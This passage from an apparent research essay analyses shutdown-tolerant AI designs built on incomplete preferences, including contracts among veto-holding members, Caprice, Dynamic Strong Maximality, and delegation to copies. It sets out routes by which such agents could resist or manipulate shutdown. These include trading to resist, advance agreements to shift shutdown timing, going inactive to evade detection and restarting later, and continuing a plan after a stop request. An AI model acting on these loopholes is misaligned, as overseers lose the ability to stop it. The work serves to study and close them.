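Members are short-sighted under the veto rule. Member 1 vetoes y because it is worse than x−, without considering that y could lead to x+. Yet the same member looks far enough ahead to sign a contract about both swaps. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is inconsistent and suggest two fixes. The members could value each option by what it is likely to lead to, but then their values would change as time ran out or new information arrived, and the contract would have to be a policy instead of a fixed ranking. Alternatively, a far-sighted designer or training process could set the preferences of a short-sighted group.

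The contract also has to be enforceable. Once the group has y, Member 2 has its favourite option and would want to veto x+. If it could, the group would keep y for certain, which is worth 0 to Member 1, less than the 0.5 it expects without a contract. Member 1 would foresee this and refuse to sign. Software agents might be able to bind each other by editing their shared code, which would make contracts easier for them than for people. Developers can make such contracts harder by not giving agents the means to bind themselves.

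Members who disagree about how likely future offers are may find no contract that suits them both. Suppose the group is sure to be offered y for x−, but Member 1 sees a 20% chance that it will be offered x+ for y, and Member 2 sees a 90% chance. Each time the group accepts y for x−, Member 1 loses 1 and Member 2 gains 2. Each time it promises to accept x+ for y, Member 1 expects to gain 0.4 and Member 2 expects to lose 0.9. Member 1 therefore wants at least 2.5 such promises, on average, for each y accepted, but Member 2 will agree to at most 2.2. If both thought the chance was 20%, Member 2 would agree to as many as 10, and they could easily make a deal. Wentworth and Lorell point out that members with different beliefs can also bet with each other, which might make a deal possible again.

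Even members with the same beliefs have to agree on terms. If the group always accepts y for x−, both members gain as long as the chance of accepting x+ is between 0.25 and 1. Member 1 wants that chance near 1, Member 2 wants it near 0.25, and either might hold out too long for better terms. One reader of the post cites the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that private information can stop a buyer and a seller from making a trade that would benefit both.

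Another reader objects that some swaps are irreversible. Two people who each want to live cannot agree to an outcome in which one of them dies as a step towards something better for both. Similarly, a group that has shut down cannot swap the short run for anything else. Contracts about shutdown therefore have to cover plans that the group can still change while it is running. Wentworth accepts that the gain disappears if a swap has no chance of happening, but notes that the group would then be indifferent between keeping the gap and filling it.

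These conditions make the argument much weaker as a prediction about every group. They are less reassuring for a team of copies of one model, because the copies would probably have similar beliefs and might be able to read each other's code.

### Avoiding the loss without a completion

In a reply to the post, Thornley objects that the veto rule, not the gaps, causes the loss, and proposes a different rule called Caprice. An agent that follows Caprice never makes a series of trades if another available series would end in an outcome that scores at least as high on every function in its utility set and higher on at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining series.

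In the example, a group that starts with x− can end with x−, y or x+, and Caprice excludes only x−. A group that starts with y can end with y or x+, and Caprice allows both. If the group tosses a coin between y and x+ in either case, the odds are the same as under the contract, and the members again expect 1 and 1.5. But the group still has its gaps. It would still toss a coin between y and x+ if one of them were slightly better, and it would still have no preference between x− and y if those were the only options. Petersen proves a similar result for a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. Thornley adds that an agent can avoid money pumps by resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it.

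A single agent can adopt Caprice on its own, but a group whose members have vetoes would again need an enforceable agreement, because Member 2 would still want to stop at y. The members could agree to judge whole series of trades together, without having to rank every option.

Wentworth replies that real agents seldom know which offers are coming. Thornley answers that an agent can treat an uncertain offer as part of a lottery. Suppose the offer of x+ for y will come with probability 0.5. Accepting y then gives an even chance of ending up with x+ or y, which is worth 1 to Member 1 and 1.5 to Member 2. Keeping x− is worth 1 to Member 1 and 0 to Member 2, so Caprice excludes it as no better for Member 1 and worse for Member 2. If the probability is only 0.3, accepting y is worth 0.6 to Member 1 and 1.7 to Member 2. Caprice then allows the group to accept or refuse, because refusing is better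 for Member 1.

This answer is right about a group that already holds x−. But before the group knows where it will start, never trading is still a clear loss. With the same probability of 0.3, a group that accepted y half the time and always accepted x+ would give its members 0.7 and 1.275, while a group that never traded would give them 0.5 and 1. Caprice rules out never trading only if the group chooses its plan before it knows its starting point.

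Thornley also argues that if an agent can see that x+ is available through y, it can plan to reach x+, so it has no need to fill its gaps. If it can't see this, it won't notice that it is missing out on x+, so the loss gives it no reason to change. Only a far-sighted designer of a short-sighted agent would have both the knowledge and the motive to fill the gaps, and a designer who wanted the agent to accept shutdown would have a reason to leave them alone.

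Filling the gaps might not help such a designer much anyway. Suppose a short-sighted agent is equally likely to meet two money pumps. In one, it misses an improved x if it chooses x. In the other, it misses an improved y if it chooses y. If it chooses x with probability p, it falls for a pump with probability

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

so committing it to x or to y makes no difference. If the pumps have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, always choosing y lowers the figure to 0.4, but only foresight can bring it to zero.

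Given the dilemma, the main remaining worry is training. Training rewards whatever preferences earn more, so it can have the same effect as a far-sighted designer without anyone intending it. Thornley concedes that this might make complete preferences hard to avoid.

Thornley also concedes that an agent could be indifferent to filling its gaps. In the example, Caprice and the contract give the members the same expected values, so neither member has a reason to insist on Caprice. An agent normally has reason to protect its preferences, since a later self with different preferences would serve it badly. Thornley points out that this reason does not extend to gaps, because a later self that had filled them would do nothing the present agent objects to. One suggested reason the agent would still leave its gaps unfilled is that filling them takes at least a little time or computation. A neutral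 agent will not spend even that much on something that does not improve runs of any given length. Whether filling a gap can improve such runs depends on what kind of group a POST agent resembles.

### POST as a committee

A POST agent behaves in some ways like a committee with one member for each possible shutdown time. Each member ranks the runs that end at its own time. The committee prefers one option to another if at least one member does and no member objects. Contracts would affect this committee differently depending on how its members regard runs that end at other times.

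Each member may judge an option only by how good it would be if shutdown came at that member's own time. The member would then have no view about runs that end at other times, which would explain why the committee has a gap between every short run and every long one. For options that give every run length some chance, the committee's rule would then be the same as Neutrality.

Alternatively, each member may count the paperclips in runs of its own length and treat every other run as worthless. This also produces gaps between runs of different lengths, provided each run contains at least one paperclip. But each member then wants shutdown to come when the run reaches that member's length. The table applies both possibilities to Thornley's example, in which the chance of a long run is 0.1 if the agent allows shutdown and 0.9 if it resists.

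| | Short-run member | Long-run member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow, valued conditionally | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Resist, valued conditionally | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Allow, valued unconditionally | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Resist, valued unconditionally | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

If the long-run and short-run members both value outcomes conditionally, both object to resisting. The long-run member considers only what happens if the run is long, so it gains nothing from making a long run more likely. It will therefore not offer the short-run member anything in exchange for resisting, and the two have no deal to make.

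If the members value outcomes unconditionally, resisting shutdown gives the long-run member 1.5 more and the short-run member 0.9 less. If the long-run member can transfer value to the short-run member, perhaps by giving way in a later choice, any transfer between 0.9 and 1.5 leaves both better off, and the committee resists. The totals in the bottom two rows are the expected numbers of paperclips, so a committee that gives its members equal weight becomes an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

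Neutrality+ fits the conditional reading. Each term uₗ(Xₗ) in its sum is the value the member for length l assigns to X if shutdown comes at that length, and the sum leaves out the probabilities of the lengths.

Conditional members still have things to trade. In an example that Thornley raised about a related proposal, investing costs an agent 1 at the first step and earns it 10 at every later step. If shutdown can come after one, two or three steps, investing is worth −1, 9 or 19. The member for the earliest shutdown will veto investing unless the others promise something in return. If the members make enough such promises, the committee will have a complete ranking of the options it faces. Neutrality+ is that ranking when the members have equal weights, and it scores investing at 27 and doing nothing at 0.

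On this reading, the contract argument is much less of a problem than Wentworth and Lorell suggest. The members fill gaps between options that have the same possible lengths, which makes the agent more useful. They keep the gaps that matter for shutdown, which are between runs of different lengths.

The unconditional reading conflicts with the principle behind Thornley's ice cream example, that an agent with no preference between several options will not pay to shift probability among them. A committee of unconditional members is more like two friends who share one cone and want different flavours. They may spin a wheel to choose the flavour because they can't agree, and still pay to bias the wheel if the one who gains compensates the other.

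A deadlocked group can have preferences between lotteries when it has none between their outcomes. Suppose one member values a short run at 1, a medium run at 0.4 and a long run at 0, while the other values them at 0, 0.9 and 2. The members disagree about every pair, so the group has a gap between any two runs. But an even chance of the short or the long run is worth 0.5 to the first member and 1 to the second, so both prefer it to the medium run by 0.1. This violates Negative Dominance, the axiom that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Lederman (2023) shows in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that the problem is general. If preferences have gaps over a rich enough set of options, Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence, which every group with a utility set obeys.

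Gaps between individual runs are therefore not enough to show that a group will ignore the chances of different run lengths. So Thornley also requires Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries (POSL), which rules out any preference between the medium run and an even chance of the other two.

### Agreements made in advance

The conditional reading protects shutdown when the members know which choice they face, but it may not when they make an agreement before they know. The following example is an illustration, not a published result.

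Suppose the agent is equally likely to face Thornley's choice between Allow and Resist or its mirror image. In the mirror image, waiting gives a short run worth 3 with probability 0.1 or a long run worth 1 with probability 0.9. Giving up one paperclip to hasten shutdown gives a short run worth 2 with probability 0.9 or a long run worth 0 with probability 0.1. Once the agent knows which choice it faces, both conditional members refuse to give up a paperclip, because doing so would leave each of them 1 worse off.

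Before the agent knows whether short or long runs will be valuable, the members can compare a policy under which it never pays with one under which it always pays. If it always pays, it resists shutdown when long runs are valuable and hastens shutdown when short runs are valuable. The overall probability of a short run is 0.5 under either policy, but if the agent always pays, most runs of each length happen when that length is valuable. The two members are in symmetrical positions, so each policy is worth the same to both.

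| How each member values a policy | Never pay | Always pay |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditionally | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Conditional on its own shutdown time | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| As if its own shutdown time were certain in either case | 2 | 1 |

Conditional members therefore agree to always pay, and so does a neutral agent, because the agreement improves the average run of each length. Thornley's remedy for gap-filling also fails here, because this improvement would lead a neutral agent to sign the contract even if signing cost up to another 0.6.

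The same effect explains Thornley's example of the robot that resists shutdown only when the agent's next step would be valuable. Thornley calls this "managing the news" and lists it as an open problem, but is reassured that it will usually require giving something up. In this example, it requires giving up a paperclip every time and is still worth doing.

The last row of the table comes from a different design, described in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024). The AI is built from two members with vetoes, one that pursues its ordinary goal and one that wants it to shut down when the shutdown button is pressed. The first acts as if nothing could cause the button to be pressed, and the second as if nothing could prevent it. If there are many possible shutdown times, the AI has one member for each. Wentworth and Lorell want these members to make contracts. Each member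 is sure it is right about the button, so it bets all its influence on being right, and whichever member turns out to be right takes control.

A conditional member treats an early shutdown as evidence about which situation the agent is in, so it can gain by changing which situations end early. A member of Wentworth and Lorell's committee instead treats its shutdown time as fixed whatever the situation, so it sees only a loss in paying to influence the button. One reader of the proposal argued that manipulation could arise, using the example of an AI that might win a lottery giving it many paperclips and control of the button. If the members conditioned on the button in the ordinary way, both would want it left unpressed after a win, because this would add a good case to the paperclip member's average and remove a bad one from the shutdown member's. Wentworth replied that the proposed members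 would not reason this way because they believe that nothing they do affects the button.

That belief is false, so an outsider who knew the real chance of a button press could win money from the AI. Wentworth and Lorell suggest adding a member that bets on the true probabilities, but do not know whether this would bring back the incentive to influence the button. They are less confident that their AI would leave the button alone than they are in their other claims, because bets with outsiders might give it a reason to interfere. A member with a veto can also threaten to block everything unless it gets a larger share, so designers would have to decide how much bargaining power each member has. Wentworth expects the members to end up acting as a single expected utility maximiser whose apparent probability of a button press mostly reflects that bargaining power. The fixed weights in Neutrality+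 similarly replace the real chances of each run length.

The advance agreement works for a neutral agent only if something holds the agent to it. Once the agent learns which choice it faces, paying makes it worse off at both lengths, so it would rather break the agreement. A binding contract would prevent that. So would the resolute choice that Thornley recommends against money pumps, if the agent made its plan early enough. Developers could check for the loophole by giving a trained model the two choices separately, then asking it to set a rule for both before it knows which one it will face. They would have to look at the rate of early shutdown in each choice, because the agreement leaves the overall rate at one half.

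## Whether planning ahead keeps gaps open

Money pumps work on agents that take trades one at a time, but an agent that compares whole plans can see where a series of trades ends. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that, with a suitable planning rule, such an agent never finishes with something worse than it could have had, while keeping its preference gaps. Petersen wrote it partly to answer Wentworth and Lorell's contract argument. Wentworth replied that the agent would act as if it had no gaps once it had picked a plan. The proofs concern a single agent that remembers what it has turned down, and a delegate or successor may not know what the original agent turned down.

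### Comparing whole plans

The usual rule for agents with gaps lets them choose any option unless they prefer another available one. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposed a stricter rule, Strong Maximality. The agent first drops every option it ranks below another. It then drops any option it ranks exactly equal to one already dropped, and repeats this step until there are no more to drop.

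Suppose an agent prefers A to B, is indifferent between B and C, and has no preference between A and C. The usual rule allows A and C, but Strong Maximality allows only A. If the agent's preferences were transitive, it would also prefer A to C, and both rules would allow only A. Bradley doesn't require transitivity. Strong Maximality always leaves at least one option if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent, which means no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one.

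Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), applies this to plans. A plan states what the agent will do at every later choice it might face. At each choice, the agent does the following:

1. It lists the plans that are still available.
2. It drops those that fail Strong Maximality.
3. From the rest, it drops any plan that was worse than another plan at an earlier choice.
4. It picks any plan that is left.

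In one money pump, the paperclip agent can swap the short run s2 for the long run l1, and then l1 for s1, a short run with one paperclip fewer than s2.

| Plan | Result | At the first choice | At the second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the first swap | s2 | allowed | no longer available |
| Accept only the first swap | l1 | allowed | allowed |
| Accept both swaps | s1 | fails step 2 | fails step 3 |

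By the second choice, the agent has given up s2 and has a gap between l1 and s1, so step 2 allows both. Step 3 excludes s1 because it is worse than s2, which was available earlier. The agent can therefore finish only with s2 or l1.

Step 3 requires memory, while comparing whole plans requires foresight. Foresight matters most in a second money pump, where the agent starts with s1 and can reach s2 only by first accepting l1. The table below shows what an agent with gaps might do in each case.

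| What the agent has | Could it drift from s2 to s1? | Could it keep s1 and miss s2? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither memory nor foresight | yes | yes |
| Memory only | no | yes |
| Foresight only | yes | no |
| Both | no | no |

Thornley had already suggested the memory part on its own in *There are no coherence theorems*, where the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has turned down. Petersen points out that an agent with complete preferences could also miss s2 through lack of foresight, if it ranked s1 and l1 equally and didn't know that l1 led to s2.

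### What the proofs cover

Petersen proves results for two kinds of agent and treats a third as obvious. A naive chooser looks ahead, picks a plan, and reconsiders at every later choice. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will do later and works backward from the end. A resolute chooser picks a plan at the start and follows it even if it later prefers something else.

| Kind of chooser | When the agent knows where every choice leads | When chance events affect the result |
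|---|---|---|
| Naive, using DSM | never finishes with a dominated outcome | follows only plans acceptable at the start, if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it |
| Sophisticated, using DSM | never finishes with a dominated outcome | follows only the best feasible plans, without that condition |
| Resolute | follows the plan it first judged acceptable | follows the plan it first judged acceptable |

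A resolute agent never departs from a plan that was acceptable at the start. This makes resolute choice the easy case, so Petersen leaves out the proofs.

The condition on naive choosers could fail under close supervision. Suppose an overseer reads an agent's plans and shuts the agent down early if it plans to resist a later request. The chance of early shutdown then depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards, so only the other two rows of the table apply.

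Sophisticated choosers need the memory step as well. Petersen shows that working backward with Strong Maximality alone can lead to a dominated outcome, because the agent compares only a few options at a time. If it compares just l1 and s1, both are acceptable. Adding s2 rules out s1 but not l1, and an agent that looks only at the last choice misses this.

All these results assume that the agent's preferences stay the same. The proofs for chance events also assume that the agent has precise beliefs and values each plan by its expected utility under every function in a utility set. Neutral agents violate Independence, so they don't choose this way and these proofs don't cover them. Petersen says in the comments that the combination of DSM with Thornley's other conditions still needed formal study.

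Chance also makes it disputable which plans are dominated. Suppose action X gives s2 if a coin lands heads and l2 if it lands tails, while action Y gives l1 on heads and s1 on tails. Both actions give an even chance of a short or a long run, and X gives one more paperclip at each length. But the agent has a preference gap between s2 and l1, the outcomes on heads, and between l2 and s1, the outcomes on tails.

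The principle of Statewise Maximality permits Y because, whichever way the coin lands, Y's outcome is not worse than X's. Stochastic Dominance requires X because X gives the same chances of better outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson defend Stochastic Dominance in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), and utility sets and Neutrality also require X in this case. An agent that followed Statewise Maximality could plan perfectly by its own standards and still give up a paperclip at each length.

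POST agents still incur a safety tax even if they avoid dominated outcomes. If a POST agent must choose between a short run with 2 coins and a long run with 100, DSM lets it choose the short run. Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely, just as the agent ignores that it could make its run longer.

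### How far past choices can narrow later ones

The worry about trammelling is that an agent's past choices might gradually settle what it does whenever it has a gap, even if it never loses anything. By Petersen's definition, trammelling happens when repeated choices shrink the set of options that the agent finds acceptable.

Petersen and Eric Chen argue that planning ahead cannot close a preference gap when the agent knows the whole decision tree. The agent chooses among complete plans at the start, so any later restriction was already part of the plan it picked. They compare the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone either way. The argument is conceptual, and Petersen offers no formal proof.

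The formal results concern agents that discover choices they had not foreseen. If the new choices lead only to outcomes the agent already knew about, no trammelling occurs. For example, suppose the agent knows about s2 and l1, picks l1, and then discovers that it can swap l1 for s2. Keeping l1 and swapping to s2 are both still acceptable.

Discovering a new outcome can cause trammelling. Suppose the agent picks l1 over s2 and then discovers that it can swap l1 for s1, which it had never considered. It has a gap between l1 and s1, but it must keep l1 because it has already turned down s2, which is better than s1. Petersen extends DSM to cover such cases, so that the agent never picks an outcome worse than one it knew it could have had earlier.

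Petersen then proves a limit on how far this can go. A comparability class is a set of options that the agent can all rank against one another but not against any option outside the set. However many new choices appear, the agent's choice stays open among at least as many options as there are comparability classes. The options that stay open are the best in each class. For a POST agent with complete preferences among runs of equal length, each run length is a class, so the choice between the best short run and the best long run always stays open.

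That guarantee is narrow. Suppose there are 100 short runs and 100 long ones, and the agent strictly ranks the runs within each length. Of the 10,000 pairs of one short and one long run, the theorem protects only the best short run paired with the best long run. For each of the other 9,999 pairs, some history of past choices would force the agent's decision. The gaps that survive every history might still be the ones an agent uses most, since it will usually aim for the best run of each length.

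The theorem also assumes that comparability is transitive, which is true of only some kinds of gaps. Suppose the paperclip agent's c ranges only from −2 to 2. A long run worth 2.5 + c then beats s1 under every function, but the agent has a gap between that run and s2. The agent can rank s1 against both, so comparability is not transitive and the runs do not divide into separate classes. This problem does not arise if the gaps between run lengths are unlimited.

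More seriously, the formal results on unforeseen choices exclude chance events. Petersen suspects that including them would not change the main conclusions, but leaves the question to later work. Thornley expects every competent agent to face lotteries that give every run length some chance, so the theorem does not cover the agents that matter most for shutdown.

### Acting as if the gap were filled

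In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that a DSM agent somehow picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. On this view, the DSM rule just "frontloads all the trammelling". We may not know in advance which complete preferences the agent will act on, but that is little reassurance if it picks a plan that keeps people from pressing the shutdown button.

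Petersen replies that picking an option once doesn't mean the agent prefers it, since the agent might pick differently if offered the same options again. The small-improvement test would show that it still has a gap. If it picks s2 half the time and l1 half the time from a menu of s1, s2 and l1, it will still pick s2 half the time when l2 replaces s1.

This reply is correct about fresh choices, and no complete ranking would predict both results. But the reply does not help someone who wants to stop an agent partway through a plan. In the mule example, shutdown depends on whether the mule would let us turn it round.

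Suppose the agent has turned down s2 and started on l1. At the end of the first step, people ask it to stop. It has arranged its work around a longer run, so stopping now would give s1. If it follows only DSM, it will always carry on, because it has already turned down something better than s1. An agent without the memory step would stop half the time. In this case, the memory that protects the agent from money pumps makes it less willing to shut down.

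Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans is not enough for shutdown. Having them is meant to support a further condition in Thornley's proposal, that the agent doesn't mind shifting probability between earlier and later shutdown. Neutrality serves as this condition in the later version. If carrying on after the request leaves the agent worse off at every run length, and both actions leave some chance of each length, a neutral agent stops. Stopping is then the only option that passes step 2, so the agent's earlier rejection of s2 makes no difference.

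Later in the exchange, Wentworth restated the question in terms of behaviour. Any agent that behaves as Thornley's proposal requires shows a preference gap in its choices, so the question is whether a capable DSM agent can keep behaving this way. Petersen's theorems don't settle this, because they are about which options an agent finds acceptable. An agent that follows Neutrality would behave as required, but nobody in the exchange had shown what happens when an agent follows both DSM and Neutrality over a long series of choices.

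Another reader suggested a test case in which an agent could go inactive to avoid detection, after arranging to restart itself later under better conditions. If the agent refuses because the plan involves a shutdown, it gives up a sure gain. If it accepts, it behaves like a committee whose members have made a deal. Whether POST prevents this depends on how designers measure the length of a run. If they count the pause as part of one long run, the plan is a way of getting more out of a run of that length, and a POST agent may prefer it.

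Developers may not be able to tell from records of ordinary use which kind of agent they have. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) studies how to test whether someone's choices fit a set of preferences when researchers cannot pick the menus. The test becomes computationally hard when the preferences are not assumed to be complete. Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by designing the menus themselves, for instance by replacing s1 with l2. They should offer each menu both as a fresh choice and in the middle of a plan, because Petersen and Wentworth expect the gap to appear in the first case but disagree about whether the second matters.

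### The cost of sticking to a plan

Thornley claims that developers can maintain POST by training agents to be resolute, since money pumps give a resolute agent no reason to fill its gaps.

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends completeness as a requirement of rationality and rejects this way out. One complaint is that a resolute agent's preference between two options depends on the past. Gustafsson's case for completeness also uses a principle of caution, which says that an agent should avoid any situation in which it might acceptably choose something worse than what it has and could not choose anything better. An agent holding s2 would then have to refuse l1, since it might later accept s1, and so would always keep s2. But an agent that knows it will remember s2 can accept l1 safely.

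Thornley answers that it doesn't matter whether resolute choice is rational. *There are no coherence theorems* distinguishes two claims that people often conflate: that rationality requires agents to satisfy an axiom, and that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. When the axiom is completeness, designers need only the second claim to be false, and it is false if they can train an agent to stick to its plans. This seems right, but it leaves open whether training would produce such an agent.

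However, a resolute agent would also keep to an advance agreement to pay for changes in its own shutdown time. DSM is safer here than full resoluteness because it uses the past only to choose among plans that are acceptable now, so the agent never has to act against its current preferences. In the money pump, the agent has a preference gap between l1 and s1, so its choice depends on its memory of s2. In the advance agreement, a neutral agent that has learned which choice it faces prefers not to pay, so its earlier plan has no influence. If designers can choose what to train, they should therefore aim for an agent that remembers the options it has turned down, rather than one that always carries out its plans.

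The drawback of this safety is that a naive neutral agent may prefer one plan at the start and abandon it later, so it can end up with a policy it originally ranked lower. Petersen's results rule this out for agents with ordinary utility sets when a condition on chance events holds, but not for neutral agents. This inconsistency is useful for shutdown, because the plan the agent abandons is the one that would have changed when it shut down.

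### Plans that pass from one agent to another

A single agent can carry its plan and memory from one choice to the next, but it may pass on neither when it delegates. Suppose a principal gives up s2 for l1 and leaves the next choice to an exact copy of itself, which knows only that it can keep l1 or swap it for s1. The copy has a preference gap between l1 and s1 and picks at random, so the outcome is s1 half the time. Both agents prefer s2 to s1, yet neither chose an option it ranked below another it could see.

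DSM does not protect the pair, because each agent applies it to a different decision tree. The copy's tree does not include s2. If the principal had told the copy about turning down s2, the copy would have kept l1.

These losses can add up along a chain of delegates. In another invented example, a principal starts with a short run worth 100 paperclips, and 20 copies handle the work in turn. Each copy gets one offer to swap the current run for one of the other length worth one paperclip less. If the gaps are unlimited, each copy accepts half the time, and the chain loses 10 paperclips on average. If every copy receives a record of the runs earlier copies gave up, the chain never loses more than one. After the first swap, the run is long and worth 99, so the next offer is a short run worth 98, which is worse than the short run worth 100 already given up.

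As long as the agents rank all runs of the same length, the record needs to list only the best run the chain has turned down at each length. With two lengths, that is two entries, however many offers came before. A developer who saw the chain lose paperclips without knowing why might instead replace the copies with delegates that have complete preferences and care only about paperclips. These delegates would refuse every swap and lose nothing, but they would have no gap to keep them from resisting shutdown.

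Agents that work at the same time need a shared plan as well. Suppose two copies each set up half of a project to finish early or late. They get s2 if both choose early, l2 if both choose late, and s1 if they choose differently, because the halves don't fit together. Each copy regards s2 and l2 as equally acceptable and tosses a coin, so they get s1 half the time. With five copies that all have to match, the chance of failure is 15/16. A single coin toss that all of them can see prevents this mismatch, and the group still has its gap between s2 and l2.

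Copies are easier to keep to a shared plan than members whose preferences differ. When a copy reaches the choice between l1 and s1, it has no preference for leaving the plan, so a reminder of s2 is enough to keep it to the plan. In a mixed group, the member with c = −1 values s1 at 0 and l1 at −1, so it would rather swap. The group needs some way to hold that member to the plan, which raises the same enforcement problem as the contracts between members with vetoes.

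The main weakness in the case of successors is the assumption that preferences stay the same. Suppose the original agent gives up s2 for l1, and developers then retrain it so that its only value of c is −1. The successor prefers s1 to l1 and swaps. A record of the earlier choice would not stop it, because l1 now fails step 2 and the record is used only to choose among options that pass. The work ends with s1, although both agents prefer s2 to s1. Petersen's theorems do not apply here, because they assume the same preferences at every choice. They can show that a gap need not harm an agent that keeps it, but they cannot show that a successor will have the gap.

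Keeping records for successors could also interfere with DReST training, which depends on the agent not remembering the run lengths it chose in earlier rounds. Planning within a run instead requires the agent to remember the options it turned down during the current task. Developers could pass on that information and leave out the lengths of previous runs, but they would need to check the record carefully, because a full log of past work would contain both.
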